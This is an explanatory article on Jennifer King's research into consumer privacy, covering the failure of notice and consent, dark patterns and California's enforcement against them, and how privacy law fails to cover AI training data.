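# Jennifer King's work on consumer privacy, dark patterns and AI data practices

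## Who is Jennifer King, and what problem does her research address?

Jennifer King is an information scientist at Stanford University who studies whether people can meaningfully agree to companies collecting their personal data. Companies in the United States usually rely on notice and consent, in which they post a privacy policy and treat use of the service as agreement to it. King thinks this arrangement has failed. Since the mid-2000s she has studied how it fails in products such as phone apps, genetic tests and, more recently, AI chatbots, and she has proposed changes to interface design and data law.

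The most obvious problem is that hardly anyone reads privacy policies. In a talk summarized in *Event recap* (Scott, 2020), King argued that there are too many policies, changing too often, for people to keep up, and that they do little except shield companies from liability. People also overestimate their legal protection. When King interviewed ten users of pregnancy-tracking apps for her doctoral dissertation, over half thought a law protected what they told the app, though US law left most data of that kind unregulated. Even people who read and understand a policy can't negotiate it, so they must accept it or go without the service.

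### The rules behind the notices

Notice and consent is a limited version of the Fair Information Practices (FIPs), principles that grew out of the 1973 recommendations of a federal advisory committee worried about new computer databanks. The FIPs give people procedural rights over data held about them: to know that a record exists, to see and correct it, and to object when someone wants to use it for a new purpose. King's dissertation, *Privacy, Disclosure, and Social Exchange Theory* (2018), recounts how Congress applied the FIPs to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974 but never to companies in general. Outside a few sectors such as banking and health care, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act only against unfair or deceptive practices, such as a company breaking its own privacy policy. A company can therefore lower its risk of violating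 its policy by promising little in it.

King mainly criticizes the FIPs for assuming that people can control their information. That assumption was reasonable in 1973, when few organizations held digital records and people mostly gave up information by filling in forms, but it no longer is. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey that King cites, nine percent of respondents felt they had a lot of control over how information about them was collected and used, and half felt they had little or none.

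Some more specific rules put the burden on the company instead. Data minimization means an organization collects only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Purpose limitation means it doesn't then reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, so a shop that takes an address to deliver a parcel can't pass it to an insurer. Privacy by design means a company builds privacy protection into a product at every stage of development. Rules also differ in what happens when a person does nothing. Under opt-in, a company can use the data only if the person agrees first, while under opt-out it can use the data unless the person objects. Most people leave settings alone, so the default often determines whether their data is used.

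California has gone further than Congress. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in effect since 2020, residents can find out what personal data a business holds about them, make the business delete it, and tell it to stop selling the data. The California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), a 2020 ballot measure that amended the CCPA, added a right to correct wrong data and a right to limit the use of sensitive data such as health details or precise location. It also extended the opt-out to data that businesses share for targeted advertising, wrote data minimization and purpose limitation into the law, and set up a state privacy regulator. But for adults the sale of data is still opt-out. A Californian who wants to stop it has to object, either to a business directly or by turning on a browser signal that sends the objection to each site she visits. Businesses covered by the law must honor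 that signal.

### From Yahoo to Stanford

King came to privacy from industry. She studied political science and sociology at the University of California, Irvine, did freelance journalism, and then worked for about seven years at internet companies. In an interview with Yoon (2022) in *Path to Online Privacy*, she describes her time at Yahoo, where she worked on users' photos and posts and had to build a system to moderate them. She saw strangers' photos posted without their consent and the harm that followed. She calls her outlook "applied", meaning that she wants to know whether a given feature will solve a problem or cause one.

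She then took a master's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, and looked for a job in privacy, but in 2006 there weren't any. Her adviser, a law professor with research money, hired her. King spent the following years on questions such as whether people can find a privacy policy on a website and why they don't read it. In 2010 she worked on an online fraud case for the FTC, her first applied work on what designers now call dark patterns. These are interfaces that coerce, manipulate or deceive users into choices that benefit the service. She also sat on two California advisory boards, one on mobile privacy policies and one on radio-frequency identification tags. She finished her doctorate in 2018.

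In May of that year Stanford Law School (2018) announced her appointment as Director of Consumer Privacy at its Center for Internet and Society (CIS). She held the post until 2020, then moved to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where she is Privacy and Data Policy Fellow. She remains a non-residential fellow at CIS. Stanford HAI (2023) reported that in September 2023 she joined a California Department of Justice working group that advises the state legislature on protecting children's data.

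Stanford CIS's *Jen King* lists a blog post she wrote as director on privacy by design and Uber's September 2018 settlement with state attorneys general over a data breach. In October 2019 she presented her dissertation experiments at Indiana University, in a talk advertised in the Ostrom Workshop's *Integrating Privacy, Personal Disclosure, and Social Exchange Theory* (2019). The next month she presented a paper on genetic testing. She spent much of 2020 working on how to replace notice and consent. Her main article on dark patterns came out in 2021, after she had left the director role.

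### Why people gave 23andMe their DNA

Much privacy research relies on the idea of a "privacy calculus", in which a person weighs the benefits of disclosing something against the risks and discloses it if the benefits are greater. But people tell pollsters they care a lot about privacy and then hand over their data anyway. Researchers call this the privacy paradox, and many have tried to explain it through biases in individual thinking. In her dissertation, King instead argues that researchers had left out the relationship between the person and the company, and above all who holds the power in it. She uses social exchange theory from sociology, which treats dealings between two parties as exchanges in which each depends on the other for something. According to this theory, the party with fewer alternatives has less power.

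The genetic testing study, *Becoming Part of Something Bigger*, comes from that project. King interviewed ten customers of 23andMe, which sells DNA tests directly to the public. She recruited six women and four men, aged from their twenties to their sixties, through two local online networks in Berkeley and talked to each for about an hour. All had paid for a kit, posted back a vial of saliva and waited some weeks for a report on their ancestry and inherited traits. King asked why they had done it, what they thought they and the company each got out of it, whether they trusted the company, and what could go wrong.

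Most of the ten 23andMe customers King spoke to had joined to learn about inherited disease. Some wanted to fill a gap in their family history, such as one left by a parent's adoption. Most were also motivated by the belief that they were helping medical research. 23andMe asks customers to opt in to a research program that combines their DNA with survey answers and shares the results with universities, nonprofits and drug companies. At least six of the ten had opted in. When King suggested to some of them that a drug company might profit from their data while they got nothing, they didn't mind, as long as somebody benefited.

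The people King interviewed did not think of their DNA as very personal. One described it as "little pieces of numbers and letters." They reasoned that DNA doesn't reveal thoughts, feelings or past behavior, whereas a search history does. King also asked everyone what they disclosed to Google, and the most common answer was "everything." One woman hid her searches from her husband but had no such worry about her genome. Most also assumed that the company had anonymized their genetic data and was interested in it only in bulk.

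In her account of the study for Stanford CIS (2019), King explains what participants had missed. DNA identifies both a person and relatives who never took a test. Police found the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer, in 2018 through a third cousin's DNA. The federal law against genetic discrimination applies to employers and health insurers but not, for example, to sellers of long-term care insurance. Customers who opt in to research generally can't choose which studies use their data, so someone who hopes to contribute to a new medicine may instead help a company create a consumer product.

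The interviews don't quite refute the privacy calculus. Several participants said they had made a fair trade, and one argued at length that the benefits of open genetic data would far outweigh the drawbacks, so they were weighing something. But the interviews undermine the idea that such a judgment amounts to informed consent, because participants took little account of the risks. They could name dangers, most often insurers, but saw them as remote, and they relied on an anonymity they had no way to check. They also hardly considered their relatives' interests. Even a careful customer couldn't solve that last problem, because a customer can't consent on behalf of a third cousin.

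The study also gives reason to doubt that opt-in consent is enough. 23andMe asked customers to opt in both to research and to sharing profiles with possible relatives. Participants liked this and it made them feel in control, but it doesn't seem to have made them any better informed.

King interviewed only ten customers from one university town, and nobody who had refused a test, so the study can't show how common these beliefs are. She calls the work exploratory. The interviews also predate the Golden State Killer arrest, which might have made the risks seem much more real.

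The worry about the company's future proved justified when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and its genetic database went up for sale. A nonprofit led by co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the database after an earlier deal with the drug company Regeneron. According to Stanford HAI's *Jennifer King*, she spoke to the Washington Post about where the data might end up and to the BBC about the privacy implications of the Regeneron deal. That October, discussing the company's earlier data breach, she told Bloomberg Law that sequenced DNA differs from other stolen data because it is "irreplaceable and immutable."

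### Does more control help?

King tested the power argument with a survey experiment in the same dissertation. She asked 250 people to imagine signing up for a fitness tracker that collects data about their bodies and location. Some read that they had to share their data with the company, and others read that they could choose whether to share it. Those with a choice rated the company as more trustworthy and the deal as fairer, and felt they had more power.

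King doesn't see this as a case for more privacy settings, for two reasons. First, people with a choice were also more comfortable disclosing. This matches earlier experiments by the economist Laura Brandimarte and colleagues, in which people given more control revealed more. A company could therefore offer more settings to get more data. Second, even people with a choice tended not to see themselves and the company as equal partners. They averaged 3.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for people without a choice. In King's reading, a choice between two unfair options doesn't reduce the unfairness.

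The experiment used an imaginary product, so it measured people's attitudes rather than what they do when they want a product. Her interviews about Google offer some evidence about behavior. Participants disliked the tracking but kept using Google, some because of their email and calendars and others because they thought every competitor did the same. Their decision to stay seems much more like the result of having few alternatives than a paradox.

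King became convinced that privacy settings and other tools for managing one's own data will never be enough. She told Yoon that the country needs a federal law with individual rights, but also collective ways of dealing with companies, because one person has little leverage over all the organizations that hold their data.

### Looking for a replacement

King took this question to a joint project between CIS and the World Economic Forum, which held workshops in San Francisco with policymakers, researchers, designers, advocates and people from industry. The project led to the Forum's white paper *Redesigning Data Privacy*, published in July 2020. According to King's summary of the paper, the group saw notice and consent as a problem of how people interact with technology, which shouldn't be left to lawyers and engineers alone. Notice and consent already works badly on screens, and sensors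 in a street have no screen on which to show a notice. The group also held that take-it-or-leave-it terms don't produce meaningful consent, and that people must be able to withdraw consent later.

King and Anne Josephine Flanagan, who led data policy work at the Forum, also wrote an article for the World Economic Forum offering nine alternatives to privacy notices. In her May 2020 talk, two months before the white paper, King went through a range of ideas from research and discussions like these. Some would leave decisions with the individual and cut the labor:

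- A personal user agent would be software that manages someone's privacy choices across services, much as a password manager handles logins.
- Algorithmic explainability would let people see what happens to their data, who controls it and what decisions it feeds into.

Data trusts, which King suggested particularly for genetic data, would move control from the individual to a community. Other proposals don't depend on people clicking "agree." Lawmakers could limit widespread surveillance in public, an independent body could develop measures of the harm that particular uses of data cause, and governments could reward companies for using data responsibly. Designers of public spaces could accommodate people who don't want sensors to record them. King also mentioned visualization tools to teach policymakers how people actually use technology, and efforts to involve marginalized communities early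 in the design process.

These ideas don't all fit together. Scott reports that participants in the discussion after the talk noticed that a data trust might pool data indefinitely and so end purpose limitation. A user agent is only useful if companies have to obey it. King ended the talk by asking whether the FIPs were too narrow a frame for the ethical questions involved.

The Forum project was also milder than King's own earlier writing. The workshop participants generally thought incentives were more powerful than prohibitions, perhaps partly because industry representatives were in the room. In her dissertation two years earlier, King had suggested much harsher measures: banning the collection of some kinds of data, severely restricting data brokers (companies that sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship), requiring opt-in consent for all data collection,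 and using antitrust law against the largest platforms.

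## How do dark patterns undermine consent, and how would King regulate them?

Some of King's proposals would take decisions about data away from the individual altogether. But as long as the law relies on people clicking "agree," companies have a reason to design screens that get them to click it. King uses the definition of dark patterns from *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021), which describes them as designs that coerce, manipulate or deceive users into decisions they didn't intend and that might harm them.

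Deception makes a person believe something false. Coercion narrows a person's options until the only sensible choice is the one the company wants. Manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how people make decisions. A company can coerce or manipulate people without saying anything untrue, and much of King's legal argument depends on this.

In March 2022 King (2022), in *Dark Patterns & Manipulative Design*, briefed the California Privacy Protection Agency, the regulator that the CPRA had set up. The types she covered included these:

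- False urgency hurries people with a deadline or shortage that isn't real. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Can’t Unsubscribe?* (2021), King described countdown timers that restart whenever the shopper reloads the page.
- Guilt-inducing wording, or "confirmshaming," makes refusal embarrassing, as with a button that reads "No thanks, I prefer paying full price."
- Nagging interrupts people repeatedly with the same request. A prompt that offers only "Yes" and "Ask me later" gives them no way to end it by refusing.
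- Double negatives make people misread their own answer. If a site puts "Yes" and "No" beside "Do Not Sell My Personal Information," a person has to click "Yes" to refuse.
- Obstruction adds work to the choice the company doesn't want, for example when customers can subscribe online but have to phone to cancel.
- Coercive consent makes agreement the price of something else. An app that finds cheap gas might refuse to work unless the driver also lets it sell her location.

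Dark patterns usually appear at decision points, where people rely on mental shortcuts. King compared them to supermarket layouts and mentioned a 2020 Berkeley ordinance that makes larger grocery stores remove unhealthy food from the checkout but lets them sell it elsewhere in the store. She told Stanford HAI that dark patterns may work especially well on people who are older, less educated or not native English speakers.

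### How an extra click gets there

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) against the carmaker American Honda describes an opt-out that takes more steps than the opt-in. Honda's websites used cookies, small files that let advertising companies follow a visitor from site to site. The choice worked like this:

1. When a visitor arrived, the advertising cookies were already on.
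2. To refuse them, she opened a settings panel, clicked a switch beside "Advertising Cookies," and then clicked "Confirm My Choices."
3. If she later returned to the panel, she found an "Allow All" button. One click turned the cookies back on and closed the panel.

So refusing took two clicks, one more than agreeing. The panel contained no lie and did let people refuse, but visitors stayed opted in if they did nothing or if they clicked the switch and left without confirming.

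The agency made no finding that Honda meant to manipulate anyone, and Honda got the tool from an outside compliance vendor. King also explains how manipulative designs can spread without bad intentions. She points to A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a screen to different visitors and keeps the one that scores best on some measure.

Suppose a company tests two cookie banners on 10,000 visitors each. The first offers "Accept All" and "Decline All," and 6,000 people accept. The second replaces "Decline All" with "Preferences," and 8,500 accept. If the team's target is the acceptance rate, it will keep the second banner without having to ask whether the additional 2,500 people wanted tracking or just wanted the banner to go away. After many such tests of wording, color and button placement, the site could become quite manipulative even though each decision looked like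 routine optimization.

King told Stanford HAI in 2021 that machine learning could make dark patterns worse. Companies can use models to generate and test thousands of versions of an ad or interface. She thought that models optimizing for clicks may well produce coercive designs, because those designs get people to buy.

### Effect instead of intent

In *Regulating Privacy Dark Patterns in Practice*, King and Stephan (2021) take their approach from the CPRA, the first US legislation to regulate dark patterns explicitly. Under the CPRA, agreement that a company obtains through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. If the company needed consent to sell someone's data, it has sold the data without permission. One advantage of this approach is that it covers manipulation nobody intended, which a law requiring proof of intent would not.

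The CPRA's definition covers any interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of" undermining people's autonomy or their ability to decide for themselves. King and her co-author Adriana Stephan, an independent researcher, read this as a test of outcomes, and they recommend it as a model for other lawmakers. The wording is less clear than they suggest, because "designed or manipulated" can suggest a purpose. Mathur and colleagues compared 19 definitions of dark patterns and put the CPRA's among the eight that involve the designer's intent. California's regulator later settled the question mostly in King and Stephan's favor.

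King and Stephan next argue that Congress should widen the FTC's authority over deceptive and unfair practices to cover coercion and manipulation. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) restates the test for unfairness, which is whether a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Honda's panel is difficult to challenge under either test, because it's hard to say what false belief the panel created, and a company could reply that anyone can avoid the injury by clicking twice.

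They also want regulators to adopt performance-based standards for a design's measured effect on users. If a rule specified only the size of a button, a company could obey it while making the wording more confusing. A performance-based standard would apply to the effect of the whole screen.

### What would a regulator measure?

King and Stephan suggest borrowing from human-centered design, in which designers study and test how a product's intended users actually behave. The "Do Not Sell" switch is a good candidate for such a test. In *Dark Patterns*, slides for another talk, King (2022) showed how confusing a plain yes/no or on/off switch is and offered a clearer one that asks "May we sell your personal information?" and spells out the current answer, "No: do not sell my personal information," next to the switch. She noted that radio buttons might work even better.

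A regulator could show each of the two versions to a random group of people and ask them to opt out of the sale of their data. It could then measure how many succeed, how long they take, and how many wrongly believe they succeeded. It could also report results separately for older people or non-native speakers, because a design can do well on average and still fail these groups.

Researchers rely more often on expert judgment than on experiments. *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* (Gunawan, Gray and colleagues, 2025) started from 79 studies of dark patterns. Experts identified and classified the designs in 36 of them, while 14 used experiments. Expert review works on live websites, but it is labor-intensive and hard to scale. King used a form of it, called heuristic analysis, as an expert witness in FTC cases against Amazon and Commerce Planet. An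 expert can explain why a screen is likely to mislead people, but estimating how many it misleads requires an experiment. A strict performance-based standard would therefore require regulators to gather more evidence, and King told the California agency to keep this expertise in mind when hiring.

Even a good experiment wouldn't fully separate manipulation from persuasion, because an honest advertisement changes people's choices too. The regulator also needs a neutral version to compare against, which may not exist because some button has to come first. The CPRA also sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" effect.

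King's questions for lawmakers, listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Manipulative UX Design & the Role of Regulation*, include whether neutral designs are realistic and enforceable. She told Stanford HAI that the main challenge is separating dark patterns from "gray" ones, and that experts should work through concrete examples to find the line. Autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, is a hard case. King considers it harmful as a default because it gets people to watch things they weren't looking for, but viewing time alone doesn't show whether someone feels trapped or is enjoying the next video.

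### Is existing law enough?

The law professor Justin Hurwitz, who testified to Congress about dark patterns in January 2020, thinks regulators should use existing consumer protection law before writing new rules. In *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, Hurwitz (2020) argues that the worst dark patterns almost certainly break that law already. All design influences behavior, Hurwitz says, and designers often can't predict how. Broader rules would make all design harder, including design that helps consumers. For the remaining dark patterns, Hurwitz would let the market and the design profession keep improving while Congress watches.

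The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group for digital advertising, took a similar position when the FTC held a workshop on dark patterns in April 2021. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is inspecting dark patterns in digital data privacy*, David LeDuc, the group's vice president of policy, wrote that legislation on dark patterns wasn't necessary and could undermine companies' efforts to educate their customers. He wanted a federal privacy law, continued self-regulation and more money for FTC enforcement.

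King agrees with part of this. In the Stanford HAI interview she said the FTC could already outlaw the worst practices, including renewing subscriptions without timely notice, slipping items into a shopping cart, and making it harder to cancel than to sign up. She disagrees about subtler designs, where she thought it unclear whether existing law supports action. At the FTC workshop she went further and called the existing ways of asking for consent online "pretty much a complete failure." If she is right, protecting ordinary practice from new rules has little benefit. She wanted notices that explain the exchange in terms people can understand, and she later suggested that the California agency consider positive standards for decision points, which would also give honest designers something definite to follow.

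Hurwitz's point about unpredictability supports both sides. If designers can't foresee what effect a screen will have, a regulator can learn little from their intentions, and testing matters more. But punishing a company for an effect nobody expected would be harsh. A sensible rule might give the company a chance to fix the problem once it knows.

### The Tip Line

The two sides also need evidence about which dark patterns people encounter. The Dark Patterns Tip Line, a website where anyone can report one, opened in 2021 under Consumer Reports. Later that year it moved to Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, where King and the lab's director, Lucy Bernholz, coordinated it. They planned to educate the public, share the reports with researchers and policymakers, and publish an analysis after about a year. King also planned a course in which students would analyze the reported examples and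 look for new ones.

Reports like these can show that a design exists and that somebody objected to it. Several reports about one company might give an investigator a lead. But they can't show how many users a dark pattern affects, or how common it is, since people choose what to send in. They probably miss the most effective manipulation, because people don't report what they haven't noticed. King hoped to narrow one gap by asking advocacy groups to help find designs that harm vulnerable communities.

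Regulators can better estimate how common dark patterns are by looking for them directly. *What are Dark Patterns?*, a guide from the law firm Koley Jessen, describes a sweep in which 26 authorities, including the FTC and the California agency, reviewed more than 1,000 websites and apps. Nearly 40 percent of the websites put obstacles in the way of privacy choices or privacy information. Dark patterns therefore seem to extend well beyond a few fraudsters, though the figure doesn't measure how users responded to them.

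### California counts the clicks

California now has detailed rules on dark patterns. The latest amendments took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *California Finalizes Updates to Existing CCPA Regulations* (2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules (2026) require businesses to offer "symmetry in choice," which means the more private option can't be longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the less private one. A banner with "Accept All" and "Preferences" breaks this requirement, as does a "yes" button that is larger or brighter than the "no" button. The rules also prohibit yes/no answers beside "Do Not Sell" and switches marked only "on" or "off." King criticized similar designs in her 2022 slides, but this doesn't show that she shaped the rules.

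The agency largely adopted the approach to intent that King and Stephan favored. A designer's intent is one factor in whether an interface is a dark pattern, but it isn't decisive. An interface still counts if the business didn't mean to impair people's choices but knows that the interface does so and doesn't fix it. This partly addresses the worry about unforeseen effects. Intent can also affect the penalty, which is up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional, before adjustment for inflation.

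The Honda case of March 2025 was an early test. In *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency announced a $632,500 fine for several alleged violations, including the asymmetrical cookie panel. The agency attributed $382,500 to 153 instances of other conduct, such as demanding too much information from people who wanted to opt out, or $2,500 per instance. The order doesn't itemize the remaining $250,000, so it doesn't show how much of the fine was for the cookie panel. Honda settled without admitting liability, and no court ruled on the agency's interpretation of symmetry.

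Lawyers who advise businesses found that reading strict. The law firm ZwillGen was surprised because Honda's panel, which explained each type of cookie and offered a separate choice for each, looked like the best in the industry. K&L Gates' *CPPA Announces Enforcement Action Against Automaker* (2025) called the reading "quite rigid." They have a point, since a panel with several choices will take more clicks than one button that accepts everything. But the remedy was modest. Honda had to add a "Reject All" button and could keep the detailed choices, so the case is weak evidence that such rules hamper honest design.

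In the Honda case, the agency counted clicks and cited no measurement of how many people the second click had put off, so it didn't quite apply the performance-based standard King and Stephan wanted either. Counting clicks is easy and gives companies a clear rule, but a harmless extra step can break that rule, while a confusing screen can pass if it takes the same number of clicks for each choice. Measurement came only afterwards, when Honda had to consult a user experience designer, who would identify groups of users and run tests, such as A/B tests, on the company's methods for handling privacy requests. The general rules also require businesses to test their opt-out methods, but don't define a passing result.

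The agency took the same practical approach in later cases. In early 2026 it took action against Ford for requiring people to verify their email address before opting out. According to Mondaq's *A Busy Week for CalPrivacy Regulators on the Opt Out Front*, the agency accepted that Ford "didn't intend" to make people prove who they were, but said it would "pursue violations regardless of intent."

That February the agency also fined PlayOn Sports $1.1 million, partly over a cookie banner with an "Agree" button and no way to refuse. Venable's *CalPrivacy’s Settlement with PlayOn Sports Signals Continued CCPA Enforcement Trends* (2026) points out that the order never called the banner a dark pattern or mentioned symmetry, so the agency evidently doesn't need the term for every bad interface. PlayOn had also sent people to opt-out tools run by industry groups, including the Network Advertising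 Initiative. According to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations*, the order made clear that referring people to these tools doesn't satisfy the law. The kind of self-regulation LeDuc defended therefore can't replace a company's own opt-out in California.

Other states have copied California's definition. Akin Gump's *The New Consumer Data Privacy Trap* notes that Colorado uses the same words, and that Connecticut adds anything the FTC calls a dark pattern. These laws are mainly about consent, but King urged the California agency to look beyond it, for example at companies that use personal data to influence people's decisions.

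### Subscriptions and the FTC

At the federal level, the FTC still relies on its tests for deception and unfairness, along with narrower laws. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, for example, requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Since 2022 the agency has brought subscription cases against Vonage, Amazon, Adobe, Uber, LA Fitness and Instacart. In October 2026, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, it joined Utah and Nevada in suing a contact lens retailer, partly over the company's disclosure of how to cancel automatic refills.

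These cases support Hurwitz's claim that existing law covers many of the worst practices. But they concern unwanted charges, and it's much easier to show injury from those than from unwanted tracking. Case-by-case enforcement hasn't stopped even the unwanted charges. The FTC reports still receiving thousands of complaints a year about subscriptions and similar offers.

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a general rule, known as the "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, shortly before businesses had to comply in full. The court held that the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects, so the agency may still have the power to issue such a rule. In March 2026 the FTC started again with a request for comments. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the FTC included no draft rule and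 asked whether a new one was needed.

New York City moved faster, with a rule that requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as they are to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). King had listed this in 2021 among the things the FTC could require right away.

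## Why does King argue that existing privacy law cannot protect people from AI's demand for data?

Rules on dark patterns govern how a company asks for consent, so they don't help people who were never asked. AI developers train many of their models on such people's data. In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), King and Caroline Meinhardt, then policy research manager at Stanford HAI, argue that privacy law was not designed for this practice.

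Their white paper makes four claims:

- AI increases companies' demand for data.
- The harms affect groups and society as well as the people whose data a company holds.
- Laws based on the FIPs mostly act after collection and leave the work to individuals.
- Newer rules on automated decisions and impact assessments don't reach the data that developers train on.

The claim about demand was partly a prediction. A system that scores loan applicants looks for patterns across many variables, and since any variable might turn out to be useful, its developer has a reason to collect them all. Chatbots need far more data. Google and Meta could draw on years of their own users' data, while newer companies such as OpenAI had to look elsewhere. The prediction has held up well. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, report that by some accounts developers have used up the public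 supply of English text and have turned to legally risky ways of getting more. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Tiffany Saade works on AI security at Cisco.)

The harms spread because a model can infer things about people whose data it wasn't trained on. Suppose a model learns from the data of a million shoppers that certain purchases tend to go with pregnancy. It can then predict that another customer is pregnant, even if she refused to share her health data. Her rights over her own data can't prevent this, because the prediction relies on a pattern in other people's data.

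King and Saade also count discrimination among the harms. They cite research in which language models recommended denying more mortgages to Black applicants than to otherwise identical white ones. This evidence supports privacy law less strongly, because a developer could remove every name from the training data and still get a biased model. King and Meinhardt accept that testing a system for bias requires some demographic data.

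### Rights that start too late

King had already criticized the FIPs for assuming that people can control their information. The white paper adds that the FIPs contain no right to refuse collection. They were written for government records, and a tax agency needs data whether or not people agree. When lawmakers applied the same principles to companies, they kept the assumption that collection is acceptable by default.

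Even the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is much stricter than US law, doesn't always require consent. A company can claim a "legitimate interest" in using the data. Meta did this in 2023, after regulators rejected its previous justification for targeting ads by behavior. Users who objected had to submit an online form. In the United States, the 2022 federal privacy bill would have required consent for sensitive data but otherwise left people to opt out.

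Data minimization is supposed to limit how much data companies collect, but a regulator first has to decide how much is too much. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Privacy in an AI Era* (2024), King noted that a company like Amazon or Google does so many things that it can justify collecting a lot of data.

Rules on automated decisions have a different gap. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A chatbot that drafts emails makes no such decision, so the rule mostly doesn't cover it, however much personal data its developer used. Where people can opt out, a job applicant still has to guess whether a human would treat her more fairly than the software. Impact assessments, in which a company studies the risks of a planned use of data, generally assume that the company already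 has the data, and without an outside standard, the company judges its own work.

California's rules on automated decisions were only a draft when the white paper came out. The final rules give businesses until January 1, 2027 to notify people and, in most cases, let them opt out when software replaces human judgment in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. They also require companies to assess the risks before using personal data to train such systems, which partly answers the complaint about training data. But the draft would have prohibited any processing whose privacy risks outweighed its benefits, and the final rules make that prohibition only a goal of the assessment.

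### Data subjects and model subjects

Individual rights are weakest against scraping, in which developers use software to copy data from websites in bulk. To explain why, King and Meinhardt use a distinction that researchers Mehtab Khan and Alex Hanna draw between data subjects, the people whose data goes into a training set, and model subjects, the people about whom the finished model makes decisions.

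Researchers at the University of Washington, for example, built the MegaFace database from more than four million images of faces, many of them old photos from the sharing site Flickr, and companies used it to train facial recognition. A child in one of those photos is a data subject, while a man whom the police arrest because a system trained on the photos picked out his face is a model subject. The arrested man knows that something happened to him, but when New York Times reporters traced some of the children's photos in 2019, none of the people who had posted them knew the photos were in the database.

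A data subject who wanted to exercise her rights would run into several problems:

- To see her data, she needs to know who has it, and developers rarely disclose their sources.
- To correct a false statement about her, she needs a developer who is able to fix it. OpenAI told Italy's privacy regulator in 2023 that it was then technically impossible to correct inaccuracies in ChatGPT.
- To delete her data, she needs more than its removal from the training set, because the trained model stays the same. Researchers are working on ways to make models "unlearn," but King and Saade report that the only certain method is to retrain the model without the data, which is very expensive.
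- Even a retrained model might infer the same facts from what other people have written.

The Italian case also complicates King's argument, because a law based on the FIPs did reach AI training there. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Italy's regulator used the GDPR to make OpenAI block it in the country until the company explained how it used personal data and let people object to training. Yet the remedy fits her criticism, because it left each Italian to find and fill in an opt-out form.

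King and Saade call existing privacy frameworks, including the GDPR, "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build foundation models. If that is literally true, strict enforcement would protect people by stopping developers from building models this way. European regulators haven't gone that far, and they accept that legitimate interest can justify training. King's argument therefore seems stronger as a claim about what regulators are willing to enforce than about what privacy principles could require. The United States has less privacy law to enforce. The FTC has made a few companies delete models, but those companies had misled their customers, whereas a developer who scrapes a stranger's blog has usually made no promise to the blogger.

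### Asking first

King and Meinhardt's first proposal is to make data collection opt-in. King told Stanford HAI that companies shouldn't collect anything about a person browsing the web until that person makes a choice such as opening an account. The white paper combines this with privacy by default, which recent children's privacy laws already use. Every account would start at its most protective setting, and regulators would decide which changes a company may request. Regulators might let a company ask to train on a customer's data, for example, but would have to settle whether consenting once could cover all future training.

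One objection to opt-in is consent fatigue, and Europe's cookie banners are good evidence for it. A 2002 EU directive led each website to ask its visitors about cookies. The banners treat trivial and serious risks alike, and many people still don't understand what they're agreeing to. King and Meinhardt call them a prime example of how not to do opt-in.

Their counterexample is a prompt Apple introduced on iPhones in 2021. When someone first opens an app, the phone asks whether the app may track them across other companies' apps and websites. Apple had previously offered the same choice as a setting that users had to find. King and Meinhardt cite an industry-wide average of about 70 percent of users refusing, and King later gave Stanford HAI a range of 80 to 90 percent, also from marketing industry reports. The exact figure is uncertain, but even the lowest estimate is a large majority.

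Apple's tracking prompt is short and appears at a sensible moment. Apple controls the prompt, so the company that wants the data can't redesign it to get more people to agree. But it covers only tracking across companies. An app can still record what people do inside it, and a chatbot developer doesn't need to follow users anywhere else to train on their conversations. The refusals show that many people say no when it's easy, but a similar prompt would do little about training data.

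### One signal for every site

Someone with eighty apps may still have to answer Apple's tracking prompt eighty times. King and Meinhardt prefer to have software repeat a person's choice automatically. Their main example is Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser signal for opting out of the sale and sharing of data. In *Explaining GPC*, Rijo (2026) describes the signal as a single line, "Sec-GPC: 1," that the browser adds to each page request. If the line is missing, the site assumes the visitor has expressed no preference.

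An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because no law required sites to obey it. King and Meinhardt thought Global Privacy Control (GPC) couldn't take over until the web's main standards body adopted it and laws enforced it. Rijo reports that, by several trackers' counts, twelve states required businesses to honor such signals at the start of 2026, although the technical standard was still a draft that June.

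In March 2024, when Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in opt-out signal, King called a California proposal on browser signals "exactly what we need." The governor vetoed a browser bill that September but a year later signed the Opt Me Out Act, which requires browser makers to offer the setting from January 1, 2027. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) suggests that people in other states will benefit too. On December 4, 2026, CalPrivacy (2026), formerly the California Privacy Protection Agency, proposed rules that would recognize GPC by name. Businesses would have to honor a signal before loading tools that track visitors to sell or share their data.

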